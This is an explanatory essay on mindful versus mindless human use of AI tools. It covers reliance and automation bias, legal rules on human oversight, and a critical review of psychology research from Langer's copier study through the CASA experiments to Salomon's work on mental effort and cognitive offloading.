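# Mindful and mindless use of AI tools: what the distinction means and how to measure it

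## What does it mean to use an AI tool mindfully or mindlessly?

People can examine an AI tool's output or pass it along without thinking about it. Researchers call the first approach mindful and the second mindless, terms that the psychologist Ellen Langer brought into the study of everyday behaviour in the 1970s. The distinction matters because a growing share of office work, study and programming consists of getting text or advice from a machine and deciding what to do with it. Employers, teachers and lawmakers often count on the user to catch the machine's mistakes.

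Suppose that two employees, Ruth and Daniel, each ask an AI assistant to summarise the same forty-page supplier contract, and both receive the same one-page summary. Ruth checks it against the clauses in the contract that would matter in a dispute, such as the cap on liability, the notice period and the automatic renewal. She finds that the summary has each of them right and forwards it unchanged to their manager. Daniel forwards his copy without reading it, so the manager receives two identical emails.

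### Attention, decision and result

Ruth and Daniel both accepted the summary and ended up with the same page. They differed only in what they paid attention to before they pressed send. Attention, decisions and results are easy to confuse. For example, people may assume that a good page came from careful work, or that a user who edits an AI's text must have thought about it.

With small changes to the story, Ruth could pay close attention and still pass on an error or make the wrong decision. Suppose the supplier changed the notice period in a side letter that nobody uploaded. Ruth's attention was good, and so was her decision given what she could see, but her manager now has a page with the wrong notice period. Or suppose Ruth misreads a badly drafted liability clause and "corrects" a summary that was right. She has then made the wrong decision despite paying close attention.

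Daniel may have sent out an accurate page without reading it. Whether that was a bad decision depends on the stakes and on the assistant's record. If a mistake could cost the company a lot of money and he has never used the assistant before, it was a bad decision, and he was lucky if the page was accurate. If the contract is the supplier's standard form, the sums are small and the assistant has summarised the same form correctly fifty times, forwarding the page unread may be defensible.

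Editing the text is no better evidence of mindful use than forwarding it unchanged. Daniel might shorten the opening sentence because he does that to every document, yet leave in a wrong renewal date. He might also habitually discard whatever the assistant writes, even when the summary is good, which is as mindless as habitually accepting bad summaries.

Some evidence suggests that whether people accept or change an AI tool's suggestion is a poor guide to how much thought they gave it. In *What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?*, Lee and Yu (2026) gave 44 students at two American universities a chatbot for their course projects. After receiving a suggestion, students marked whether they would accept or adapt it and wrote down why. Those who accepted were more satisfied with the chatbot's responses (4.63 against 4.14), but the difference in how critically the two groups evaluated information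 was well within chance (1.44 for those who accepted and 1.61 for those who adapted). Lee and Yu conclude that being critical depends on the reasoning behind a decision, which the decision alone does not reveal.

The study supports that conclusion only weakly. The published standard errors imply about 16 students in one group and 28 in the other, and a comparison that small will usually miss all but large differences. The procedure also made everyone stop and give a reason, which Daniel did not do. Some of the reasons were vague. One student who accepted the suggestions wrote, "I found the responses to be appropriate and helpful", which either Ruth or Daniel could have written. The case for separating attention from decision rests mostly on reasoning from examples like the contract.

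### The vocabulary

Mindlessness means acting on a familiar routine or category without paying attention to the details that should matter in the current case. Daniel applied his routine for documents that look finished to a contract that had its own renewal clause. Acting mindlessly doesn't imply stupidity or laziness, since much skilled work relies on routine and a mindless act can be quick and correct.

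Mindful engagement means deliberate, effortful attention to a task and to what the tool contributes to it, with readiness to depart from the tool. This readiness is essential. If Ruth had already decided to send the page whatever she found, her comparison of the clauses would not have been mindful. This sense of the word is unrelated to meditation, because mindful engagement with a contract summary consists largely of judging it, while meditative mindfulness usually involves noticing one's thoughts and sensations without judging them.

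Reliance is acting on a tool's output, whether or not the user examined it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats reliance as a behaviour and distinguishes it from trust, which is a state of mind. Someone who distrusts the assistant may still rely on it because a summary is due in half an hour. Ruth and Daniel relied on the assistant to the same degree.

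Overreliance is accepting wrong output or delegating what the tool cannot do well. Underreliance is failing to use help that would have been good. For tasks with no single correct answer, Ibrahim and colleagues propose that a user overrelies if she relies on the tool and does not get the outcome she wanted. On that definition, Ruth overrelied because of the side letter, even though she checked, while Daniel relied appropriately if his page happens to be right. The definition is a workable way to count harm, but it does not take attention into account.

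Even reliance is harder to detect than it looks. If a user's final answer matches the tool's, the user may have followed the tool or may simply have agreed with it already. Many experiments therefore collect the person's own answer first, then show the AI's answer, and count how often people switch. Where the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the "weight of advice", which is the distance the person moved divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice:

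weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If someone first estimates the yearly cost of the contract at £100,000, then settles on £120,000 after seeing the assistant's figure of £140,000, their weight of advice is 0.5. This measures how far the person moved toward the assistant's figure, but it does not show whether they went back to the price schedule or just split the difference.

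Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself, and so to follow its advice or miss what it fails to flag. Daniel could pass on a wrong notice period, or never learn of an automatic renewal that the summary left out. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the bias was known in aviation long before language models existed, and that psychologists explain it mainly by where people direct their attention. Fatigue, workload, training, screen design and accountability for the outcome all appear to affect it. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that efforts to prevent the bias can have the opposite effect and teach people to discount all of the system's output.

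### What "human in the loop" means

Organisations that worry about such failures often answer that there is a human in the loop. *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, from the newsletter behavioralengineer, defines this as a person who reviews, approves, changes or can overrule an AI-generated outcome. The phrase describes a position in a process, and Daniel was in that position. He could have read the page, changed it or held it back, and an auditor of the workflow would find a human checkpoint between the assistant and the manager.

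Much regulation also starts from the idea of position and power. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the economic researcher Johannes Walter describes human oversight at its most basic as the ability to intervene or overrule, and complains that too many people treat it as a panacea. The EU's AI Act goes somewhat further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring, education or asylum decisions. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must build these systems so that overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output, and can "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

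In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth objects that the Act leaves open whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job. He overstates the point about skills, since Article 26(2) requires the organisations that deploy such systems to choose overseers with competence and training. His point about attention is stronger. He says that people become exhausted when they must check a great volume of AI output, and passive when they sign off on output that is nearly always right. The same person can experience both problems in one day, and the remedies conflict.

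British law comes closer to testing whether the person is thinking. Under the UK's data-protection law, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. In its draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (automated decision-making), the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says a reviewer should have the authority to alter the decision, understand the system's limitations and take the relevant facts into account. The reviewer should do this for every decision about a person, not just in occasional spot checks.

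The ICO has also examined how employers use automated tools to recruit staff, in work that began before the law had its current wording. Most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and selected the candidates. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-ranked applicants. In one case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. Although the manager clicks the button to reject each one, the ICO classes these rejections as solely automated.

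The findings cover only employers with whom the regulator had engaged, numbering over 30 according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, so they cannot establish how common the practice is. But the case study does show that the same manager, with the same training and the same screen, can weigh one application properly and let the next one through without proper thought. A chart of the process would not show this difference, so whether someone is thinking has to be assessed for each decision.

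The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that rules should require reviewers to demonstrate that they can override the system, because having a reviewer present is not enough. Such a rule would help by screening out people who lack the knowledge or authority to disagree. But Daniel would still pass, because he failed to read the contract despite being able to.

### Why attention is hard to measure

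Nobody can observe attention directly. Laux and Ruschemeier call awareness "a subjective internal state" and note that a court would need proof of its absence to punish it. Courts do infer states of mind, such as intent in criminal trials. However, a single decision will rarely be enough to prove automation bias, because a bias is a pattern and one wrongly accepted output may be an honest mistake. Experts might check time stamps for signs that a reviewer was not paying attention, but this evidence is indirect.

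Identifying automation bias also requires knowing what the right decision would have been. A summary of a contract's notice period can be checked against the contract, but other tasks have no such reference. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool whose maker treats selection as unfair if one group's rate falls below 80% of another's. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the tool fails its maker's own standard. The employer's reviewer may still judge the selection fair and let it stand. An observer would have to settle what fairness required before calling that automation bias.

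Conversation records are limited in a different way, because they miss any checking done elsewhere. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, sorts users by whether they use AI output directly, try to understand it, adapt it, critique it or reject it. Direct use means appearing to copy the output without follow-up questions or edits. Ruth and Daniel would both be placed in that category, because Ruth did her checking in another window. The scheme has an option for conversations where engagement cannot be assessed, but nothing in Ruth's conversation would show that it belonged there.

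The hardest problem is telling whether Daniel chose not to read the page. He might have considered the small sums and the assistant's fifty accurate summaries and concluded that he didn't need to read it, or he might not have thought about it at all. He would have sent the same email just as quickly in either case.

Researchers therefore always have to infer attention from something else. They can ask users how they work with AI, as in the questionnaire behind *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025). They can examine users' choices, especially whether users accept an answer in which the researchers have planted a mistake. They can record behaviour during the task, such as the follow-up questions and clicks on sources that Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking. Or they can look for after-effects, for instance by asking Ruth and Daniel a week later,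 without the page in front of them, how much notice the company has to give.

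## Where did the idea of mindless behaviour towards computers come from?

Psychologists studied mindless behaviour between people before anyone looked for it between people and machines. In the 1970s Ellen Langer, a psychologist at Harvard, began to doubt her field's assumption that people mostly pay attention to what others tell them and act on it. Two decades later Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, and Youngme Moon of Harvard used her idea to explain why people were polite to computers they knew were machines. Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the results of the best-known experiments from both periods, and few of those experiments tested whether people accept what a machine tells them.

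### The copying machine

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, described an experiment beside a photocopier at the City University of New York. An experimenter sat in the library within sight of the machine and waited for someone to put papers on it. Just before that person paid, the experimenter came over, mentioned having 5 pages (or 20), and asked to go first in one of three ways:

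- with no reason: "May I use the xerox machine?"
- with an empty reason, by adding "because I have to make copies" to the same question
- with a real reason, by adding "because I'm in a rush" instead

Having to make copies explains nothing, since that is why anyone uses a copier. Langer and colleagues called it "placebic" information, after the placebo. They also varied how much it cost to say yes. A favour counted as small if the other person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as big if the other person had fewer. The 120 people in the experiment agreed at these rates:

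| Reason given | Small favour | Big favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| "I have to make copies" | 93% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| "I'm in a rush" | 94% of 16 people | 42% of 24 people |

The empty reason adds no information, so someone who listened to the words would treat it like no reason at all. People did this when the favour was big, but when it was small, they treated the empty reason like a real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people asked for a small favour were following a script, a sequence learned from many similar encounters, in which a favour plus a reason leads to a yes. The word "because" fitted the script, so they did not take in what came after it. When the favour was a bigger inconvenience, people listened to the reason.

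The paper also explains that people acting mindlessly miss important details because they have met situations that looked the same many times and believe they already know the details. Langer and colleagues added that such behaviour "has all the external earmarks of mindful action". An observer at the copier, for example, would have seen a polite request, a reason and what looked like a considered yes.

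The evidence is weaker than the study's fame suggests. For small favours, 14 of 15 people agreed after the empty reason and 9 of 15 after none. An exact test comparing these groups gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Langer and colleagues reported a significant result for small favours, but they compared everyone who heard a reason, good or empty (29 of 31 agreed), with those who heard none. For big favours, the advantage of a real reason was not significant at the 0.05 level (p between 0.05 and 0.10).

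The evidence that effort makes people start thinking is even weaker, because it depends on comparing the empty reason's effect on small and big favours. The empty reason raised compliance by 33 percentage points for small favours and not at all for big ones, but the groups were so small that the standard error of this difference is about 19 points. The experimenters also could not fully control the size of the favour, which depended on how many pages people had brought, and the man who ran half of the sessions knew the hypotheses.

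Even if the result were solid, it might not show mindlessness. People may hear the redundant clause as a sign of courtesy and respond to that courtesy attentively. Or they may decide that a request to make five copies is too minor to question, much as Daniel might decide that a low-value contract isn't worth reading. That decision would explain why people didn't hold out for a good reason, but not why an empty reason worked better than none.

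In their next experiment, Langer and colleagues posted a pointless five-item questionnaire to 40 physicians and 40 people picked at random from the Manhattan telephone directory. Some covering letters had a form that the researchers assumed was familiar (a signed request or an unsigned demand), and the others had an unusual one (an unsigned request or a signed demand). Physicians returned 55% of the questionnaires that came with a familiar letter and 32% of the rest. The random group returned 20% of those with a familiar letter and 37% of the rest. Langer and colleagues suggested afterwards that office workers were probably used to different letters. If either pattern can count as following a script, researchers need to establish what the script is before they run the test. Langer and colleagues did this for their third experiment by collecting 83 memoranda from secretaries' wastepaper baskets.

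In 1985 the consumer psychologist Valerie Folkes published a partial replication of the copier experiment. In one of her studies, with 82 people, the asker gave a reason that was either within their control ("because I don't want to wait") or outside it ("because I feel really sick"). People agreed less often when the reason was impatience, and they could hardly have told the two reasons apart without listening. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, included requests from the original experiment and did not reproduce its pattern. Folkes had changed some wordings and conditions, so her studies did not establish whether an exact repeat would succeed. Langer and her co-authors replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, and that nothing in the new data contradicted this.

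That reply is far more modest than the lesson most readers took away. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that people at the copier accepted almost any statement phrased as an explanation, and the marketing professor Jonah Berger, in his book *Magic Words*, credited the result to the power of the word "because". Both accounts fit only the results for small favours. When small and large favours are combined, a real reason worked better than an empty one, with 63% of people agreeing when given a real reason, 50% when given an empty one and 38% when given none.

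### Premature cognitive commitment

Learning a script takes many repetitions. Langer also described a quicker way to become mindless, which she called premature cognitive commitment. A person accepts information the first time they encounter it, without considering other ways to understand it, and later applies it where it does not fit. The commitment is premature because they make it before knowing how they will use the information.

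Suppose that on Daniel's first day a colleague mentions that the office's AI assistant is "the one for contracts". Daniel has no contract to deal with and no reason to question the remark. Six months later he asks the assistant for his first contract summary and forwards it unread, because he thinks of the assistant as a specialist. He has no habit of forwarding contract summaries, so advice to watch out for habits would not help him. He would have to question whether his colleague's remark, which he accepted when it didn't matter, was true.

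### From the copier to the computer

Nass (1992) first attributed people's social behaviour towards computers to anthropomorphism rather than mindlessness. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, the abstract of a talk at Stanford, he reported that people who knew computers well still judged them by social rules, such as the rule that praise from others is worth more than self-praise. In one experiment, people disliked and distrusted a computer that praised its own work in its own voice. When a second voice criticised the computer's work, they found that voice cleverer but less friendly, according to the Stanford University News Service. The talk's title became the name of a research programme, usually shortened to CASA.

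By 2000 Nass had changed his mind about the cause. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, he and Moon argued that computers give off cues that people associate with other people, such as a voice or the ability to respond. These cues trigger a social script, which the user follows without asking whether it suits a machine. The argument parallels Langer's, with the human-like cue in place of the word "because".

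Most of the supporting experiments took a known finding about how people treat one another and replaced one of the people with a computer. To test politeness, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance, some on that same computer and others on a different one. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) reports that participants gave more positive ratings when they answered on the computer they were rating, much as people soften their criticism of a colleague who asks for it in person.

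Fogg and Nass tested whether people reciprocate help from a computer. They had people look up information on a helpful or unhelpful computer, then asked them to do the tedious job of comparing colours for a computer. People did more work for a computer that had helped them than for a different one.

*Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (Lombard and Xu, 2021) describes the gender experiment, in which researchers gave computers a male or a female voice. Participants thought the computer with the female voice knew more about love and relationships and the one with the male voice knew more about technical subjects.

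The television experiment was about premature cognitive commitment. People watched news and entertainment programmes on identical sets, and the researchers told some of them that one set was normally used for news and the other for entertainment. Nass and Moon report that viewers thought a specialist set provided better content than a set used for everything, even though the label had no bearing on the programme.

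The television study comes closest to the problem of passing on an AI tool's output, because it concerns how people judge content. A company could make its assistant seem more credible by presenting it as a legal specialist, even if it ran on the same system as a general assistant. The politeness and reciprocity experiments are less relevant because they concern manners, and a user can be polite to an AI tool and still read its output carefully.

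### Why Nass and Moon rejected anthropomorphism

Nass and Moon defined anthropomorphism as a "thoughtful, sincere belief that the object has human characteristics". Their participants, mostly adults with plenty of computer experience, did not appear to hold that belief. They treated computers socially while denying that computers warranted it. Nass and Moon therefore rejected anthropomorphism as the explanation and concluded that the behaviour was mindless.

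They also considered whether people were being social on purpose, for example out of courtesy to the programmer. The politeness experiment counts against this, because participants had no reason to think different people had programmed the two computers. Courtesy to a programmer should therefore have made the ratings kinder on either machine.

This is a good argument against the view that users secretly think computers are people, but a weaker one for mindlessness, because much of it relies on self-reports. Someone may know that a computer has no feelings, follow the social convention anyway because it is easy and pleasant, and then deny it out of embarrassment when a researcher asks. Nass and Moon's definition of anthropomorphism also requires sincere belief, but people can treat a thing as if it had intentions without believing that it does, as when they complain that the car doesn't want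 to start.

Nass's work is also hard to combine with Langer's for another reason. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) claimed that the tendency to treat media like real life applies to everyone, and that "thinking will not make it go away". They traced it to evolution, arguing that the human brain developed long before there were media to confuse with real people. Langer's account implies nearly the opposite, since a slightly larger favour was supposed to be enough to make people think. If social responses to computers survive reflection, they are more like an optical illusion, which persists after the viewer has measured the lines, than a lapse of attention. The two accounts call for different remedies, because a reminder to pay attention might interrupt a habit but would not stop a response that survives reflection.

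Nass and Moon acknowledged part of the problem themselves. Their theory, they wrote, "fails to pinpoint precisely when and why mindless behavior will occur".

### How closely do people treat computers like people?

Many of the early experiments compared computers only with other computers, so they could show that people followed some social rules with computers, but not that people treated computers as they would treat a person. *Social reactions toward people vs. computers* (Aharoni and Fridlund, 2007) made that comparison by varying only whether the partner was labelled a person or a computer.

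Forty psychology students went through a mock job interview. Each student heard the same ten questions in the same recorded male voice, distorted so that it could pass for a person or a machine. The researchers told half the students that the interviewer was a human speaking over a poor internet connection and the other half that it was an artificially intelligent program. A hidden camera recorded the students' reactions. At the end, the interviewer accepted or rejected each student according to a plan fixed in advance.

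Students who believed their interviewer was human smiled during 13% of the questions on average, compared with 8% for those who believed it was a computer. They also made more effort to keep the conversation going, adding a remark after a pause on 47% of questions, compared with 28%. Yet they rated the interviewer as no more likeable, sociable or expert. Students who got the job rated the interviewer more favourably, whether they believed it was a person or a machine.

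This is a problem for the theory, because the label alone made people less social towards the computer. It is also a problem for measuring social responses with questionnaires, since the students' faces showed a difference that did not appear in their ratings. But the experiment was small. Aharoni and Fridlund could use only two of the seven kinds of behaviour that the judges coded, and signs of politeness were among the measures they had to drop. Many students also doubted that the "human" was human, although this would tend to shrink the difference between the groups.

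The same pattern appeared in typed conversation. In *Media inequality in conversation*, Schechtman and Horowitz (2003) had people chat with a computer that gave scripted replies, but told some of them that they were talking to a person in the next room. Those people showed many more of the behaviours that establish a relationship than the others did. More recently, *One size fits all?* adapted a task that measures small acts of consideration between people for use with robots. Participants were less considerate towards the robots than people are towards one another. These results are compatible with a weaker version of Nass and Moon's claim, that people are somewhat social towards computers but clearly more so towards people.

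### Mindful and mindless anthropomorphism

Later researchers questioned whether anthropomorphism and mindlessness were alternatives, as Nass and Moon had treated them, because people might see a machine as human-like without thinking about it. Kim and Sundar (2012), in *Anthropomorphism of computers*, tested this with a health website, varying whether it had a human-like character and how interactive it was.

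Kim and Sundar measured mindful anthropomorphism by asking participants directly whether the site seemed humanlike, natural or lifelike. They measured mindless anthropomorphism by asking how well words such as "likable", "sociable", "friendly" and "personal" described it. Participants denied that the interactive site was humanlike but still applied these words to it, and Kim and Sundar took this as evidence of mindless anthropomorphism.

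The second set of questions may not measure what Kim and Sundar hoped. Xu, Chen and Huang (2022) point out in *Deep mind in social responses to technologies* that a participant can think carefully about whether a website is friendly and decide that it is. "Friendly" can also mean easy to use. Kim and Sundar themselves conceded that they had directed participants' answers to the character on the site rather than the site itself.

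In 2010, the communication researcher Eun-Ju Lee used computers that flattered their users to test two explanations for why such flattery works. It worked no better from a cartoon character than from plain text, though it should have if flattery works because people see the computer as human. It did work better, to some extent, on less analytical people, which fits the idea that flattery works because people aren't thinking. Lee still called the result equivocal, since being a less analytical person is not the same as being mindless on a given occasion.

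Lombard and Xu combined the two explanations in a revised theory, "Media Are Social Actors". Which explanation applies depends on the cues a device gives. A primary cue is enough by itself to make a device seem like a social being. Their examples are a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a human or animal shape. Size, movement, a mechanical voice and the use of language are secondary cues, which have less power. Lombard and Xu expect people to respond mindlessly to a device with many strong cues, such as a lifelike robot. When people treat a device with few cues socially, as when a driver names a car, they are probably doing so knowingly.

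The theory makes more definite predictions than its predecessor, but it is unclear what it implies for a chatbot that communicates only in text. Such a chatbot has no face, voice or body, and language is only a secondary cue in the theory. But Lombard and Xu also say that a device's ability to respond should be enough on its own to trigger social reactions, and a chatbot responds to every message. The theory is also hard to refute, because when a study finds that people do not treat machines like humans, Lombard and Xu answer that people also treat children, strangers and friends differently from one another.

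Xu, Chen and Huang then tested the two mechanisms against each other in an experiment with 834 people recruited online. The participants compared pairs of technologies from a list of 14 that included hardcover books, televisions and smart speakers. For each pair, they judged how different the two were in trustworthiness and in making a user feel that the technology was communicating. Half of the participants, the "mindful" condition, marked each technology's human-like features before making these comparisons. The others made the comparisons first.

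Xu and colleagues used each group's answers to build a map that placed similar technologies close together. The two maps were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.94 for the feeling of communication and 0.90 for trustworthiness. They reasoned that the unprompted group must have taken in the human-like features without deliberating about them, and concluded that mindlessness explains more than mindfulness does.

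That conclusion goes further than the data. The maps show that prompting people to think about human-like features made little difference, but people can think without a prompt. Judging how far a television and a book differ in making someone feel "involved" seems to require reflection. Both groups also knew that a robot is unlike a book, which would make their maps agree whether or not they were reflecting. Xu and colleagues objected to Kim and Sundar's study on the grounds that a questionnaire may itself make people think, but the same objection applies to the study by Xu and colleagues.

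### Repeating the politeness experiment

CASA had long been influential when *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reported the first direct replication of the theory's original politeness study. Participants did not rate a computer more kindly when that computer asked for the rating, so the original effect did not appear. Heyselaar argues that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once they are used to it.

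A failed replication decades later fits that account, but it also fits a simpler one, that the original result was a fluke or much smaller than it looked. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect, while older adults still do, especially those between 43 and 51. If that holds up, it would favour a real change between generations over the simpler explanation. However, a result that is strongest in one nine-year age band needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

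*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that, if novelty is what matters, chatbots should still produce social responses, because they are still emerging and give more advanced social cues than a desktop computer could. Results so far are mixed. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated, with some changes, a 2019 study of chatbots that write in a conversational, human style. The style still made the chatbot seem more like a social presence, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original. Heyselaar's account would predict this decline as people get used to chatbots, but the original study may also have overestimated the effects, as first studies often do.

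In a student thesis from 2025–26, Ludlage found that polite and rude conversations left people with different impressions, but that whether they believed they were talking to a human or a bot made no difference to their emotions. This would fit Nass and Moon's account. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from a student project and the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

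Chatbots also complicate the idea that people apply scripts from human conversation to computers. Some researchers have revised the theory to say that people learn scripts specifically for media, instead of reusing the ones they use with each other. When someone types "please" to an assistant, the word alone doesn't show whether they are following a habit from human conversation, following a habit formed with chatbots, or acting on a considered belief that polite requests get better answers.

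### Politeness and uncritical acceptance

Being polite to a machine and accepting its answers uncritically are both called mindless, but a person can do either without the other. Ruth might thank the assistant for its summary out of habit and then check every clause against the contract, while Daniel might type a curt order and forward the result unread. Ruth overlooks the fact that the machine has no feelings to hurt, but this doesn't affect how well she checks the summary. Daniel doesn't consider whether the summary is right. The educational psychologist Gavriel Salomon contrasted this lack of attention to the work with mindful engagement, and most of the CASA experiments did not measure it.

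The clearest evidence for a link comes from Nass, Fogg and Moon's teamwork experiment, in which 56 students ranked 12 items, such as a flashlight and a quart of water, by their importance for survival in the desert. Each student then discussed the items with a computer that had a different ranking, and ranked them again. The researchers told half of the students to expect the same evaluation as the computer. The rest expected to be evaluated only on their own work.

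The students who shared the computer's fate felt more like its teammates and moved their rankings further towards its ranking. The difference between the groups, calculated from the published statistics, was roughly 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. These students also rated the computer's information as more relevant, helpful and insightful, although every student got the same information. The computer's ranking reflected no knowledge of deserts, because the program produced it by reordering the student's own list. An item the student had put second, for example, came out fifth.

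The result links acceptance to a social feeling, but not clearly to mindlessness. Students who expected to share an evaluation with the computer had a practical reason to coordinate with it, and they may have thought about that reason. The experimenters also tried a purely social cue, telling some students that they and the "blue computer" were on the blue team, but this had no effect on how far they shifted. Like the weight of advice, the measure captures how far people shifted, not whether they considered the computer's arguments.

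Other evidence is about trust. Lombard and Xu cite studies in which a face or a human-sounding voice made a computer character seem more trustworthy, and one in which people felt less responsible for a task when they worked with a humanlike robot than with a machinelike one. Kim and Sundar thought mindless anthropomorphism could affect how credible people find the information on a website. People who trust an assistant more and feel less responsible for the result may well check it less. But someone can trust a tool and still check it, and these studies were not designed to count missed errors.

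In Lee's flattery experiment, however, participants whose minds were busy with something else became more suspicious of the computer's feedback. They should have been the most ready to accept it if social responses and uncritical acceptance both came from a lack of thought. Perhaps suspicion took less effort, in which case people can reject a computer's answer as mindlessly as they accept one. None of these experiments recorded whether participants examined the computer's claims before agreeing or disagreeing, so they don't show whether a friendlier assistant would make Daniel any less likely to read the contract.

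## What counts as mindful engagement when a tool does part of the thinking?

Gavriel Salomon studied how much thought people give to the material, which most of the computer experiments left out. He started with children watching television and later turned to computers. Other researchers have since proposed ways to distinguish someone who thinks with a tool from someone who has stopped thinking. None of them would call Daniel engaged if he never thought to read the summary, but they disagree about whether he counts as engaged if he had good reasons not to read it.

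### Mental effort

In *The Differential Investment of Mental Effort in Learning from Different Sources*, Salomon wanted to know how much mental effort children put into learning from television compared with print. He defined that effort as the number of "nonautomatic elaborations" a person applies to the material, and thought it captured the essence of mindful processing. For example, most adults read the words of a renewal clause automatically, but working out that the clause commits the company to another year is a nonautomatic elaboration.

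Salomon's best-known study dates from 1984. According to *Television Is Still “Easy” and Print Is Still “Tough”?* (2018), a review of research on the idea, he first asked sixth graders how they saw television and print and how well they thought they could learn from each. A week later, some watched a silent film and the others read a story with comparable content. The readers reported more effort and scored higher on a test. Children who were confident about learning from print tended to report more effort when reading, but those who were confident about learning from television tended to report less when watching. Salomon concluded that people try less hard with material that looks easy, especially if they are confident.

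This might be why a tidy one-page summary gets less scrutiny than a forty-page contract. The review also describes 2012 work by Rieh and colleagues, who found that people put more effort into searching a library system than into using a web search engine, which they thought was easier.

The evidence for Salomon's explanation is mixed. The children rated their own effort, so those who thought television was easy may have reported little effort because of that belief, even if they had concentrated hard. Beentjes surveyed Dutch sixth graders in 1989, and they too reported more effort for books, but neither link between confidence and effort appeared. Their confidence depended on the subject, with television seeming better for sport and print for maths. Effort also depended on the purpose. Children reported more effort when Salomon and Leigh told them to watch or read to learn than when they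 did so for fun, and the increase was larger for television.

Salomon (1985), in *Information Technologies*, applied the argument to computers. He thought a computer's promise depended less on its features than on how mindfully learners used them. Learners could take the "low road", practising until their responses were nearly automatic, or the "high road", which requires deliberate thought. He thought the high road was better for learning concepts but warned that learners often do not take it on their own. Whether they do depends on what he called volitional mindfulness, which varies with the material and with the learner's personality and attitudes.

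Salomon also hoped that a computer's partner-like relationship with learners could help keep them mindful. Nass and Moon later took social behaviour towards computers as a sign of mindlessness. Both could be right, since someone might thank a chatbot out of habit and still stop to think about a good question in its reply.

### Effects with a tool and effects of it

In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) distinguished two benefits of using a tool. Effects *with* a technology are what a person achieves while using it, and effects *of* a technology are what the person gains from it and can still use later without it. In *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies*, Salomon (1998) gives the example of a metronome. Playing the piano more rhythmically while it ticks is an effect with the metronome, and a better general sense of rhythm is an effect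 of it.

Someone can perform well with a tool without learning to do the task unaided. A pianist could easily keep perfect time with a metronome but lose it when the metronome is switched off. Ruth might likewise produce excellent summaries for a year by asking the assistant to find the renewal clause in every contract, then be unable to find one herself when the assistant is down. If she instead has to look for the clause before the assistant shows her where it is, her summaries will take longer this month, but she may be quicker at finding such clauses unaided next year.

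Salomon and his co-authors argued that both kinds of effect depend on the user's mindful engagement. This was more plausible in 1991 than it is now for effects with a tool. In *Person-plus*, Perkins mocks the belief that people will take advantage of a tool simply because it is there, which he calls the "fingertip effect". Students with word processors could have restructured their essays, but mostly corrected their spelling and printed neat copies. They had to do any restructuring themselves, but an AI assistant can do that kind of work for the user, so Daniel can get a good summary without any engagement.

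Lasting effects of a tool don't always require mindful engagement either. Perkins describes slow arithmetic learners who benefited from timed drills that made basic sums automatic. He thought it fine to leave all the decisions to the drill, because the aim was a skill that needs no decisions. This is Salomon's low road. The 1991 claim holds up better for understanding, such as knowing why a liability cap matters, than for lasting benefits in general.

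The 1991 paper also discusses whether ability belongs to the person or to the person and machine together. If only the joint result counts, Ruth and Daniel did equally well. Perkins favours judging the pair, and he sees nothing wrong with letting outside things make many decisions, as people do when they follow good instructions for assembling a stereo. But he thinks a person should usually keep what he calls higher-order knowledge, meaning a field's ways of solving problems and justifying answers, because people need it constantly and in many settings, and it is compact enough to remember. On this view, Ruth can leave the notice period in the file, but she needs to know which clauses cause disputes and how to tell if a summary of them is wrong.

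### From question to answer

Researchers after Salomon have focused more on what happens when someone hands over a particular task. This is often called cognitive offloading, a term psychologists usually trace to a 2016 paper by Risko and Gilbert. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) summarises the idea as using the body or the physical environment to reduce mental strain. People do this when they tilt their heads to read a sideways page or when they save passwords on a computer.

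Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "offloading" more narrowly, to mean a strategic choice by someone who keeps reasoning and uses the tool to help. They contrast it with cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts the AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. Surrender would count as offloading under the broader definition because it reduces mental strain.

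The contrast is part of Shaw and Nave's Tri-System Theory. Psychologists have long divided thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add System 3, the artificial reasoning that people now consult. It is external, automated, based on data and able to respond to the user, and it can combine with the other two systems in several ways.

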